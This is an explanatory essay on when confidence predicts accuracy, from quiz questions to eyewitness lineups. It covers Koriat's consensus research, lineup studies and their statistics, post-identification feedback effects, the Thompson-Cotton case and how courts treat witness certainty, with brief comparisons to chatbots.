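In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting proposed that overconfidence comes from how quiz questions are selected. In their theory, someone asked which of two cities is larger looks for a cue that separates them, such as which one she has heard of. She reports how often that cue has worked in her experience as her confidence. Suppose it works for 80 of every 100 pairs of cities. If a quiz writer who prefers surprising answers uses the 20 pairs for which it fails and only 20 for which it works, she will be 80 percent confident and 50 percent right, even though she has judged correctly how often the cue works for cities in general.

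*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) describes experiments that compared questions experimenters had picked informally with questions drawn at random from a whole class. In the first experiment, people got 53 percent of the picked questions right and 72 percent of the random ones. They were strongly overconfident on the picked questions but not on the random ones.

Moore and Healy point out that the hard-easy effect might explain this whole result, because a random draw includes many simple questions and people are less overconfident on those. The theory also has trouble explaining overconfidence in everyday predictions. Plous cites experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues in which people predicted their own and others' behaviour. Over more than 10,000 judgements, they were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 points.

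Koriat's experiment supports the useful part of the theory. He gave 120 students at the University of Haifa two-choice questions on general knowledge, geography, the sizes of lines and shapes, and other people's preferences. He then analysed 62 questions that most students got right and 62 that most got wrong, with majorities of about the same size. The students were 70 percent confident on both sets, but they got 69 percent of the first set right and only 31 percent of the second. Random noise in the confidence ratings can't produce the second result, because students with sound private judgement would mostly have chosen the other answer.

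Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve (0.5 is chance), also reversed. It was 0.60 for the questions most students got right and 0.43 for those most got wrong, so on the second set they were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Over all the questions it was 0.52, barely above chance. In an earlier study, with questions about countries that Koriat had drawn at random, it was 0.67. These figures depend on the questions as well as the people. People look good at knowing what they know on a fair sample of the world's questions because the popular answer to most of those questions is right.

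### Where the feeling comes from

To explain why confidence usually predicts accuracy but sometimes predicts error, Koriat started from the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that they would recognise an answer, whether or not they can recall it. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) argued that people learn whether they know something only by trying to retrieve it. He rejected earlier psychologists' view that the mind contains something like a computer's file directory, which can show that a name is in memory before anyone retrieves it.

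When a person tries to recall an answer, part of a word, a face, a related fact, or a different answer may come to mind. Nothing marks these as right or wrong, so she relies on how much comes to mind and how easily and vividly it comes. The more that comes, the stronger her feeling that she knows the answer. If she does find an answer, she uses the same impressions to judge whether it is correct. The feeling is usually a good guide, because what people have learned brings more true things to mind than false ones, but it misleads them when the search brings up the wrong things.

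Koriat gives the example of two people asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. One says "Andorra" and the other says "Liechtenstein". Both have searched their memory and found a name, and neither can check whether it is right. But an experimenter, who knows the answer is Andorra, would traditionally have counted the second reply as a failure to remember and asked only that person about their feeling of knowing.

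In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested the account by asking 36 students 95 questions. The students tried to recall each answer, rated their chance of picking it out from four options, and later took that multiple-choice test. Koriat scored each question on how many students offered an answer and how many of those answers were right. The students' ratings, which measured their feeling of knowing, were higher for questions that prompted more answers, whether or not they could later recognise the right one. Higher ratings predicted success on questions that mostly prompted right answers, but on questions that mostly prompted wrong ones, they were either unrelated to success or predicted failure.

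### When most people are wrong

Koriat describes a geography question about which city is further north, Toronto or Venice. Toronto brings to mind Canada, snow and ice hockey, while Venice brings to mind Italy, summer holidays and the Mediterranean. These associations are accurate and all suggest Toronto, but Venice is more than a degree of latitude further north. Climate is a good cue for most pairs of cities, so people get no sign while answering that it is a poor one here.

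If the question is like the average misleading one in Koriat's experiment, about 69 people in 100 will say Toronto, with 71 percent confidence, and 31 will say Venice, with 67 percent confidence. A listener who hears one person from each side and believes the more confident one will choose the wrong city more often than not.

Koriat found this reversal in 16 experiments, on tasks that included guessing the meaning of foreign words, comparing the lengths of lines and remembering sentences. In all of them, people were more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was right. For 114 of the 120 students, confidence tended to rise with the popularity of the answer.

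His explanation is that people draw their clues from much the same pool, and feel sure when the clues they draw agree. If 70 percent of the clues favour Toronto, and each person draws three at random and goes with the majority, about 78 percent of people will answer Toronto. Of those, 44 percent will have drawn three clues that all agree, compared with 13 percent of the people who answer Venice. The people who answer Toronto will therefore be more confident on average, whether or not Toronto is the correct answer.

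Confidence is a useful sign of accuracy when the cues people rely on are valid for the questions being asked. Weather forecasters, who can check their cues against the next day's weather, are well calibrated. To name a country's capital, most people rely on how famous a city is, which works for France, Japan and Egypt but fails for Australia, Turkey and Brazil. A woman writing a pub quiz could reasonably trust her brother's confidence if she picked countries at random, but it would be of little use or would mislead her if she chose capitals to catch people out. Asking his friends as well would not help much, because they rely on the same cue.

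## Witness confidence at the first identification

Quiz players make the same mistake when they rely on the same misleading cue. A witness looking for a culprit among photographs usually has a better cue, which is how strongly each face matches the one in memory. In most cases only the culprit's face will match strongly, so confidence should be a good guide to accuracy as long as it comes from memory alone.

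Police test a witness's memory with a lineup, typically of six photographs. One shows the suspect, who may be innocent. The other five show fillers, people who look roughly like the culprit but whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying the culprit isn't there. A witness who picks at random will choose a filler five times in six, and no one is imprisoned as a result of that mistake.

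Police rarely learn for certain whether a suspect was guilty, so most of the evidence comes from mock crimes. Volunteers watch a video of someone snatching a purse, for example. Some then see a lineup that includes the thief, and the rest see one in which a similar-looking person has replaced the thief. Researchers often don't designate an innocent suspect in the second lineup, so they estimate how many witnesses would have picked one by dividing the total number of picks from that lineup by six, the number of faces in it. This assumes that each face is equally likely to be picked. They then use the estimate to calculate suspect-identification accuracy, the share of the suspects picked who are guilty.

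### Pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells set out five "pristine" conditions under which they think a witness's confidence can be trusted. The first is that the lineup contains only one suspect. Jennifer Thompson's tentative identification of Ronald Cotton, whom DNA evidence later cleared of raping her, did not meet this condition. Every photograph she saw showed a suspect, so no choice could have revealed that she was mistaken.

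The second condition is that the suspect must not stand out in the lineup. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. He became a suspect because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help, and he closely resembled the real attacker. When a sketch leads to a suspect in this way, the fillers need to resemble the sketch too, not just fit the victim's verbal description.

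The other three conditions concern the officer who runs the lineup. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may be absent, does not know which photograph shows the suspect and so cannot steer the choice, and records the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone's comments can change it. All five apply to the first test of the witness's memory, because a face the witness has already seen in one lineup will look more familiar in the next.

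Wixted and Wells reanalysed 20 studies designed to meet these conditions, and in most of them high-confidence identifications of a suspect were at least 95 percent correct. In the 15 studies that used a confidence scale from 0 to 100, witnesses who gave 90 or more were right 97.1 percent of the time on average, and no study's figure was below 94.2 percent. Witnesses who gave 20 or less were right 63.7 percent of the time on average, with a range across studies of 37.5 to 83.3 percent.

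Confident identifications are much less accurate when the lineup is unfair. In one experiment that Wixted and Wells describe, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, confident identifications were right about 66 percent of the time. When every face had it, or the researchers covered it up, the figure was about 86 percent. Wixted and Wells could not explain why even the higher figure was well below 95 percent.

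### How a memory becomes a level of confidence

Psychologists explain these results with signal-detection theory. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) uses a simple version, in which each face produces a signal in the witness's mind that reflects how well it matches memory. Signals from innocent faces follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from the culprit's face follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average, called d′, which is larger when the memory is better.

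The witness considers only the face with the strongest signal. The witness rejects the lineup if that signal is below a first threshold, and otherwise picks the face with low, medium or high confidence, depending on how many further thresholds the signal passes.

For real witnesses in Houston who saw all six photographs together, Wixted and Mickes estimated d′ at 2.93 and the three thresholds at 1.27, 1.73 and 2.28. With those values, about 74 percent of signals from the culprit exceed the highest threshold, compared with about 1 percent of signals from an innocent face. About 7 percent of signals from the culprit and 6 percent from an innocent face fall between the lowest and middle thresholds. A signal in that range is almost as likely to come from an innocent face as from the culprit, so a low-confidence identification is weak evidence.

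### The Houston lineups

The Houston figures come from 348 lineups that the police department's robbery division ran in 2013. The officers did not know which photograph showed the suspect, and the witnesses had never met the suspects before the crime. Witnesses rated their confidence at one of three levels. At the highest level, they picked a suspect 71 times and a filler 17 times. At the lowest, they picked a suspect 15 times and a filler 54 times.

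Nobody knows which of those suspects were guilty, but the filler picks allow a rough estimate of how many were. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should attract about a fifth as many picks as the five fillers together. Witnesses confidently picked fillers 17 times, so they confidently picked about three innocent suspects, and probably fewer, since some of the filler picks came from lineups that contained the culprit. That leaves about 68 of the 71 suspects guilty, or 96 percent. In the full model, about 97 percent of suspects identified with high confidence were guilty, compared with about 50 percent of those identified with low confidence.

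The model also estimated that only 35 percent of the lineups contained a guilty suspect, without using data on who was guilty. Witnesses picked the suspect in only 114 of the 348 lineups, and they were highly confident in most of those picks. Witnesses with poor memories would have missed many culprits, but they would rarely have been so confident about the ones they picked. The model fits both facts best if the witnesses remembered well and most lineups had no culprit.

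Wixted and Mickes checked the method on a laboratory study in which they knew which lineups contained the culprit. Ayala, Smith and Wells had shown 6,230 people a mock crime at simulated distances from 10 to 210 feet and then tested them with lineups much like Houston's. When half the suspects were guilty, identifications made with high confidence were again about 97 percent accurate. Wixted and Mickes then pooled the data as if they did not know which lineups contained the culprit, and used the model to estimate the share that did. The estimate was 45 percent for photographs shown together, where the true figure was 50 percent, and 60 percent for photographs shown one at a time, where the true figure was 61 percent.

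Critics had worried that innocent suspects in Houston might have stood out, perhaps because a witness had already seen them on social media. If so, the 97 percent figure would be too high. In an earlier check, 49 people were given only the description of the culprit and asked to find the suspect in 30 of the lineups. They picked the suspect 18 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. But this check could not detect whether a witness had seen the suspect's photograph elsewhere, so Wixted and Mickes refitted the model, allowing innocent suspects to produce stronger signals than fillers. The fit did not improve, and the estimate stayed at 35 percent. A large bias is therefore unlikely, though 348 lineups may be too few to detect a small one.

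### The right number for a court

The laboratory study also shows how much measured accuracy depends on what counts as an error. The table uses the study's simultaneous lineups, in which witnesses saw all the photographs together. The culprit was in 1,390 of these lineups and absent from 1,383. The counts of innocent suspects picked are estimates, equal to a sixth of all picks from lineups without the culprit.

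| Stated confidence | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Fillers picked | Accuracy, suspects only | Accuracy, fillers counted as errors | Accuracy, suspects only, if 35% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (90–100) | 414 | 9 | 60 | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| Medium (70–80) | 219 | 20 | 143 | 92% | 57% | 85% |
| Low (0–60) | 262 | 65 | 474 | 80% | 33% | 68% |

When witnesses were highly confident, 414 of the 423 suspects they picked were guilty, or 98 percent. If the 60 fillers they picked also count as errors, they were right in 414 of 483 cases, or 86 percent. The two methods differ much more at low confidence, where the first gives 80 percent and the second gives 33 percent.

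A court needs the first number, because nobody prosecutes a filler. The court already knows that the witness picked the suspect and must decide whether the suspect is guilty. The accuracy of a language model's answers is more like the second number. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia has no list of cities already known to be wrong, so they can't use one to catch a mistake before believing it. Holding a model to the witnesses' 98 percent would be unfair, because the lineup removed most of their errors.

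The second number is also the one to compare with witnesses' stated confidence. A witness who is "90 percent sure" means there is a 90 percent chance that the chosen face is the culprit's, so the witness is wrong if the face is a filler's. When Wixted and Wells counted filler picks as errors in their 15 studies, average confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly. Both methods leave out witnesses who reject the lineup.

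### How many suspects are guilty

The first two accuracy columns in the table depend on the experimenters' decision to put the culprit in about half of the lineups. To adjust for a different share, compare how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect with how often they pick an innocent one. At high confidence, they picked the suspect in 29.8 percent of lineups with the culprit and about 0.65 percent of those without, so a confident pick was about 46 times as likely if the suspect was guilty. At low confidence the ratio was only about 4. By Bayes' rule:

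odds of guilt after the identification = odds of guilt before it × this ratio

If 35 percent of suspects are guilty, the model's estimate for Houston, the odds of guilt before the identification are 35 to 65, or 0.54. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 25 to 1, or a 96 percent chance of guilt. Multiplying them by 4 gives about 2.2 to 1, or 68 percent. If only 10 percent of suspects were guilty, the chances would fall to 84 and 31 percent.

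Police can affect this because they decide how much evidence to require before they put someone in a lineup. Wixted and Wells cite a national survey in which more than a third of American investigators said they needed no evidence. In a sample of 306 lineups from Northern California, police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40 percent of cases and minimal evidence in another 30 percent.

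The share of suspects who are guilty changes again before trial, because most guilty defendants plead guilty. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 98 percent are correct. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial but only 3 percent of the 9,800 guilty ones do, the courts will try 200 innocent people and 294 guilty ones, so about 40 percent of the defendants at trial will be innocent. Under other assumptions about who is charged and who pleads guilty, 96 percent of the identifications that reach trial are correct. An expert therefore can't simply quote a laboratory figure to a jury as the chance that the defendant is guilty.

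### When the witness had a poor view

Distance, bad light and a short glimpse all weaken memory, so it seems natural to trust a confident witness less if the view was poor. Wixted and Mickes argue that this is mostly a mistake. In their account, witnesses know when they had a poor view and require a stronger match before they say they are sure. Psychologists call this a constant-likelihood-ratio rule. The witness is highly confident only when the signal is at least some number of times, k, as likely to come from the culprit as from an innocent face. With the bell curves described above, that requires

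threshold = ln(k) / d′ + d′ / 2

Suppose k is 20. If d′ is 2, the threshold is about 2.5, and about 31 percent of culprits' signals and 0.6 percent of innocent people's exceed it. If a worse view lowers d′ to 1, the threshold rises to about 3.5, and the shares fall to about 0.6 and 0.02 percent. Confident identifications of the culprit become about fifty times rarer. But if the witness sees a single face that is equally likely to be the culprit's or an innocent person's, the accuracy of confident identifications falls only from 98 to 96 percent.

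The results of Ayala and colleagues' experiment were similar. At 10 feet, 33 percent of participants identified a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3 percent did, 33 people in all, and an estimated 89 percent of their identifications were correct. That figure was again high largely because many wrong picks landed on fillers and so didn't count as suspect identifications. At 210 feet, nearly half of all high-confidence picks were fillers. These witnesses were much too confident, but a court could still have put a fair amount of trust in their identifications of suspects.

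Accuracy held up less well in an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020), which tested 3,762 people at three distances. Confident identifications of suspects were about 97 percent accurate at 3 metres but 63 percent accurate at 20 metres, where d′ was only 0.29. The 63 percent figure rests on just 19 identifications, about seven of them of innocent suspects. Wixted and Mickes estimated the seven by dividing the number of confident picks from culprit-absent lineups by six, so roughly 40 people confidently picked a wrong face. Wixted and Mickes suggest that a few careless participants could have lowered the figure, but 40 is more than a few. A better objection is that real witnesses who did not see the culprit's face can tell the police so and never view a lineup, whereas participants in these experiments did not have that option.

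Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021) looked for the same effect in the Houston data. When no more than one viewing condition was poor, 87 percent of high-confidence picks were of the suspect and the rest were of fillers. When two or more were poor, the suspect's share fell to 71 percent. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes replied with the laboratory data, where the culprit was known. They found pairs of distances with shares close to those in Houston, 88 and 73 percent, and calculated that 98 and 96 percent of the suspects picked with high confidence were guilty. Both sides can be right, because Giacona and colleagues measured how often confident witnesses pick a filler, who is known to be innocent, while Wixted and Mickes measured how often a suspect picked by a confident witness is guilty.

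The most realistic of these experiments used virtual reality. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,055 children and adults a theft in a park. Two men were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds before stealing a woman's bags, and participants then saw a lineup for each man. Memory was poor in both versions, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66. No adult who was "very sure" picked a culprit, so Moore and colleagues could not calculate their accuracy. The adults had become cautious, as the likelihood-ratio account predicts. Children who were very sure were right about 56 percent of the time, barely above chance.

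All these researchers agree that confidence must stop predicting accuracy when memory is poor enough, but they disagree about how poor that is. Moore and colleagues add that a court usually can't tell how good a real witness's memory was. Confident identifications are rare after a poor view, so if a court knows only that a witness was confident, the witness probably didn't have a poor view. That rarity is much less reassuring if the court already knows that the witness was standing a long way off.

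### Children, race and single suspects

In the virtual-reality study, the youngest children were the least cautious when the culprit was absent. Those aged 5 to 8 said they were "very sure" of 34 percent of their answers, compared with 10 percent for those aged 9 to 13 and 4 percent for adults. When children were very sure, the younger group's identifications of suspects were only slightly better than chance. The older group's were about 70 percent accurate, but that figure rests on only six correct identifications.

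Children do much better after a good view. Moore and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which high-confidence identifications were 87 percent accurate at ages 4 to 6, 91 percent at ages 7 to 9 and 97 percent at ages 10 to 17. Moore and colleagues require at least 95 percent accuracy, so they count the two younger groups as exceptions to Wixted and Wells's claim. Some of their other exceptions, including adults over 30 and a delay of only ten minutes before the lineup, also depend on that strict standard.

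People generally recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races. Wixted and Wells cite one study in which confident identifications were about equally accurate whether or not the face was of the witness's own race, and most of the identifications in Houston were of someone of another race. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026) tested 202 White and 203 Asian participants in *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* and found that White participants' confidence matched their accuracy better for White faces than for Asian ones, except at medium-high confidence. The lineups may explain part of this difference, because a face that stands out attracts confident mistakes whatever its race. By one measure, 3.5 and 4.1 of the six faces were plausible choices in the two White lineups without the culprit, compared with only 1.6 and 2.4 in the two Asian ones.

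Police often use showups, which have no fillers. They take the witness to see one person they have detained, usually soon after the crime. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that more than 60 percent of American police agencies use showups. In earlier live showups, high-confidence identifications were 75 to 90 percent accurate, which is lower than is usual for lineups. Lower accuracy is expected because, without fillers, every mistaken identification is of the suspect.

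Mickes and colleagues ran live showups with 229 visitors to a science festival in Bristol. Each visitor looked at an actor for ten seconds from 12 feet away and, about five minutes later, saw either the same actor or another of the same gender and race. Identifications that were confident and quick were more likely to be right, and confident rejections were a sign of innocence. In 153 real showups from two American jurisdictions, witnesses' confidence also rose with the strength of the evidence in the case. The strength of the evidence is only a rough substitute for knowing who was guilty, because the evidence against an innocent person can sometimes look strong.

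### The dispute over real cases

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, whose research showed how easily misleading information can change a memory, was at first fairly welcoming to Wixted and Wells's conclusions. In a commentary, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) credited them with "important new findings". In another commentary, *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) went further than Wixted and Wells. They argued that confidence can indicate accuracy even when conditions are not pristine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. A jury might therefore learn more from a witness's confidence than from whether the police had followed the rules.

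Three years later, Loftus joined Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues in a much sharper criticism, *Convicting with confidence?* (2020). They objected to what they called the "confidence trumps all" message, and cited a 2019 New York trial at which Wixted testified that a witness's initial confidence is the most important factor in judging whether an identification is reliable.

Part of the dispute is about people cleared by DNA evidence. Wixted and other researchers had cited Brandon Garrett's study of the trial records to claim that the witnesses in these cases were not confident at first. Garrett, a co-author of the criticism, replied that the records don't show this. Of 161 trials with a mistaken witness, 34 included testimony that the witness had been unsure at first. In 64, the witness had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 the witness claimed never to have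 seen the attacker's face. Some trials had more than one of these problems, and 91 had at least one. The other 70 had no record of any, but those witnesses may still have been unsure at first. Full recordings of the identification existed in only four cases.

Berkowitz and colleagues also argue that the first lineup may not be the first test of a witness's memory. They imagine a shop assistant who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photograph of an arrested man. He decides the man is his attacker, takes the newspaper to the police, and then confidently picks him from a lineup. The lineup could meet all five conditions and his confidence would still be worthless. Similar cases may be common. In a registry of American exonerations, 703 people had been convicted partly because of a mistaken witness, and in 321 of those cases a witness's memory had first made the person a suspect.

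Wixted and Mickes now reject "confidence trumps all" as a reading of their message. They accept that an identification can be unreliable if something contaminated the witness's memory before the first test, and they want courts to consider other evidence, such as how quickly the witness decided. But they still think confident mistakes are rare at a proper first lineup, because researchers have found few in the cases of people cleared by DNA evidence. Garrett's figures weaken that argument, since in most of those cases nobody recorded how confident the witness was at the time.

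## How feedback and repetition inflate confidence

Almost all the mistaken witnesses in Garrett's DNA cases were certain by the time of trial. The American Prospect quotes him describing one who said the defendant was the attacker "or it is his twin brother" and another who was "one hundred and twenty" percent sure. Some testified that they had been unsure at first. Others may also have been unsure without saying so, because witnesses who become certain tend to forget their earlier doubts.

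### Jennifer Thompson and Ronald Cotton

In the summer of 1984, a man broke into the home of Jennifer Thompson, a college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. She studied his face so she could identify him. Days later, police showed her six photographs. She hesitated for nearly five minutes, then chose Ronald Cotton's and said, "I think this is the guy." When she asked the detectives whether she had done okay, they replied, "You did great," according to Criminal Legal News' *Eyewitness Misidentification*. In Frontline's interview *Jennifer Thompson*, she recalled them saying, "We thought this might be the one."

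Police then showed her a live lineup, in which Cotton was the only man whose photograph she had already seen. She hesitated again and said, "This looks the most like him" (Gronlund and Benjamin, *The new science of eyewitness memory*, 2018). Officers told her she had picked the same man both times, and she felt "a huge amount of relief".

At the 1985 trial, she confidently identified Cotton. The jurors convicted him without knowing how unsure she had been. The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015) reports that in prison Cotton met Bobby Poole, a convicted rapist who looked so much like him that people often confused the two. Poole told an inmate that he was Thompson's attacker. At a second trial in 1987, Cotton's lawyer brought Poole into the courtroom while the jury was outside, but Thompson did not recognise him. The jury convicted Cotton again, and he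 spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him and identified Poole as the rapist.

In 2000 Thompson wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she chose the photograph. Nobody had asked her for a confidence rating in 1984, and Gronlund and Benjamin report that she said "Yeah. This is the one" just before the more tentative words. But she took five minutes to choose, which is unusually long for someone who is completely confident. Wixted and Wells put more blame on the legal system than on Thompson, because the courts relied on her confidence at trial and ignored her earlier doubt.

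### The feedback experiments

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested whether a single remark could cause such a change. Volunteers tried to pick a gunman from a lineup that did not include him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenters then told some of them, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect." They told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the identification, including how certain they had been when they made it.

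Witnesses who heard a remark confirming their identification remembered being more certain of it than witnesses who heard nothing. They also remembered getting a better view of the gunman and paying closer attention to him, though the remark came too late to affect either.

*The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined later experiments with 7,000 participants in total. Slides presented to the National Academies, *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, list the effects as the difference, in standard deviations, between the average answers with and without confirming feedback. The effect was 0.98 for both remembered certainty and willingness to testify, 0.58 for the quality of the view and 0.48 for attention. If answers follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 0.98 means that about 84 percent of witnesses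 who hear the feedback will remember more certainty than the average witness who doesn't.

Most of the witnesses in Wells and Bradfield's study said the feedback had not influenced their answers about confidence, but it had influenced them as much as it influenced those who said it had.

Wells and Bradfield suggest that people form little memory of how sure they are at the time. When asked later, people work out an answer from what they now know. If they picked the right man, they reason, they must have had a good view and felt sure. In a follow-up experiment, witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty, view and attention before they received any feedback. This largely removed the effect of the feedback, presumably because they had an earlier judgement to remember.

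*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) found that confirming feedback distorted witnesses' memories just as much after 48 hours as it did immediately. The researchers showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft, then a six-photo lineup without him. All the students picked someone, some after the experimenter urged them to try. The researchers had expected a two-day wait before the feedback to reduce the distortion by giving witnesses time to think, but witnesses left to themselves apparently don't reflect on how sure they were.

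Every witness in these experiments was wrong, and some had chosen reluctantly. Other experiments show that feedback inflates the confidence of accurate witnesses less than that of mistaken ones. This makes confidence less useful to courts, because it narrows the gap in confidence between the two groups.

### How feedback affects guesses

In *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) separated witnesses who recognised a culprit from those who guessed. In their online experiment, 1,565 people watched a video of four football fans attacking a rival fan at a bus station. Each then saw four lineups, two with a culprit and two without.

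After each choice, including a choice to reject the lineup, participants saw one of two messages on screen. Bell and colleagues assigned the messages at random, whether or not the choice was right. The positive message was "You did very well! This matches what most people answered." The negative one said that most people had given a different answer. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent.

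No one can see from a single choice whether a witness recognised the face, so Bell and colleagues used a model with several possible routes to each response. A witness may recognise the culprit. If not, the witness may pick the suspect because that photograph stands out. Failing that, the witness may guess, and one guess in six will land on the suspect. For a lineup that includes the culprit:

chance of picking the culprit = r + (1 − r) × [s + (1 − s) × g / 6]

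Here r is the chance of recognising the culprit (estimated at about 0.30), s is the chance of picking the suspect because their photograph stands out (about 0.06), and g is the chance of guessing at a face when neither of those happens (about 0.55). These estimates give a 40 percent chance of picking the culprit. About a quarter of those correct picks would come from an unfair photograph or a lucky guess.

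Feedback didn't change these estimates, which is a check on the model, since the feedback came after the choice. It did change the confidence ratings, most of all for guesses. When witnesses had recognised the culprit or noticed his absence, high confidence was 72 percent as common after negative feedback as after positive feedback. When they had guessed at a face, it was 24 percent as common.

The published counts also show how much feedback changed the value of high confidence (a rating above 70 percent) as evidence of accuracy. "Correct" means the witness picked a culprit, and the last column excludes filler picks, as a court would.

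| Message | Faces picked | Correct | Picked with high confidence | Correct at high confidence | Correct at high confidence, suspects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1,916 | 32% | 394 | 61% | 87% |
| Positive | 1,960 | 32% | 872 | 43% | 77% |

Accuracy stayed at 32 percent, but the number of confident picks more than doubled. Witnesses reported high confidence in 35 picks of innocent suspects after the negative message and in 109 after the positive one. Every choice was followed by one message or the other, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from praise and how much from discouragement.

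### Other sources of false certainty

The messages in that experiment described what other people had answered, and real witnesses also talk to one another. Wixted and Wells cite a 1994 study in which witnesses became more confident after hearing that another witness had identified the same person. The increase in confidence would be reasonable if the other witness had an independent memory of the culprit, but not if both had made the same mistake or one had influenced the other.

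An officer who knows which person is the suspect can raise a witness's confidence without meaning to. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe gave volunteers a script for running a lineup and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, though he was not in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person the volunteer expected were much more confident than witnesses who picked the same person when the volunteer expected nobody in particular. Videotapes showed differences in how the volunteers behaved after the choice. All the volunteers thought they had given no feedback, and 95 percent of the witnesses thought they had received none.

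Seeing the same suspect again can also make a witness more confident. Garrett's *Introduction*, a 2012 essay on wrongful convictions, describes the case of John Jerome White in Georgia. An elderly woman who had survived a sexual assault was unsure when she picked White's photograph. Police then told her they had "caught somebody" and showed her a live lineup in which White was the only person who had also been in the photographs. She picked him again, and at trial she pointed to him and said "that's him". DNA tests later identified the attacker as James Parham, who had stood in the same lineup as a filler. Seeing White's photograph had probably made his face more familiar to her, and she may have mistaken that familiarity for a memory of the crime.

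Rehearsal can have a similar effect. In a 1981 experiment, witnesses became more confident when they expected cross-examination and researchers encouraged them to prepare for it. Going over an event repeatedly makes it come to mind more easily and vividly, and Koriat's work on the feeling of knowing showed that people take ease as a sign that they are right. Repeated questioning by police and lawyers gives a witness many chances to rehearse. The decision to prosecute may also seem like confirmation. Ruth Horry, a psychologist at Swansea University, told The Marshall Project that witnesses come to think they must have been right, since otherwise the police would not be prosecuting.

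That reasoning makes some sense. A witness who learns that she picked the suspect also learns that she did not pick a filler, who is known to be innocent, so her chance of being right has gone up. But the jury already knows that the defendant was the suspect, so if it treats her added confidence as further evidence, it counts the same fact twice.

### Why the first record matters

All these influences can raise confidence without making the identification more accurate. They can also remove differences in confidence between witnesses. If witnesses who were sure at first and witnesses who were guessing all say "I'm certain" at trial, a jury can't use their certainty to tell them apart.

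The differences are easier to see before feedback. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom who answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. Even before they knew, their answers to several questions reliably distinguished the two groups.

A useful record of confidence therefore has to come from the first test, before anyone has reacted to the choice. Asking witnesses at trial how sure they were at the lineup can't replace it, because feedback distorts that memory. Comparisons with chatbots need the same caution, since a chatbot's confidence may change after a user praises or challenges its first answer.

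### What courts do with confidence

In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the US Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A judge first decides whether police used an impermissibly suggestive procedure. If they did, the judge can still admit the identification if it seems reliable, based on factors that include the witness's certainty, view and attention. As Wells and colleagues point out, feedback can inflate witnesses' reports of all three. A suggestive remark can therefore make the identification look reliable enough to admit. The Court did urge judges to consider the witness's certainty at the time of the identification, but that helps only if someone recorded it.

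New Jersey's Supreme Court broke with this approach in 2011, writing that research on memory cast doubt on the existing framework (FindLaw, *State of New Jersey v. Larry R. Henderson*). It required fuller jury instructions, tailored to each case (Midpage, *State v. Henderson*). The following year it adopted a rule on recording identifications made outside court and revised three model jury instructions (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 2012). Judges now told jurors that confidence "is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy", but also that some research had found highly confident witnesses more likely to be right.

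Wixted and Wells object that these instructions don't distinguish confidence at a first, fair lineup from confidence at trial. A jury that ignored both would not be swayed by Thompson's certainty at trial, but it would also miss the doubt in her initial "I think", and might still trust her because she had looked closely at her attacker. Supreme courts in Georgia and Utah went further than New Jersey and discouraged judges from listing certainty among the factors for jurors to consider. Massachusetts came closer to the research by warning jurors to be especially careful when a witness did not express the same certainty at the first identification.

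In 2015 Wells was still accusing Wixted of exaggerating how well initial confidence predicts accuracy, but The Marshall Project reported that they agreed jurors should use only initial confidence, and only if the lineup was fair and someone recorded the witness's words. At the time, thirteen states required police to record confidence and to have lineups run by officers who did not know which person was the suspect.

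Brown, Newirth and Scheck of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, replied that jurors might not be able to disregard a witness who sounds certain in court, even if a judge told them to. This is a serious problem, and it suggests that judges should sometimes keep the courtroom statement of certainty from the jury. Jurors may also make too much of early doubt. Carol DaRonch was unsure when she first identified Ted Bundy, who had tried to kidnap her, and she was right. Early doubt makes an identification weak evidence, but other evidence can still prove the case.

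Without a recording, lawyers also have to rely on witnesses to remember what the police told them. Stephen Charman found that witnesses remember feedback better after making an identification, as Ghelman reports in *Are eyewitnesses certain that what they remember is true?* (2026).

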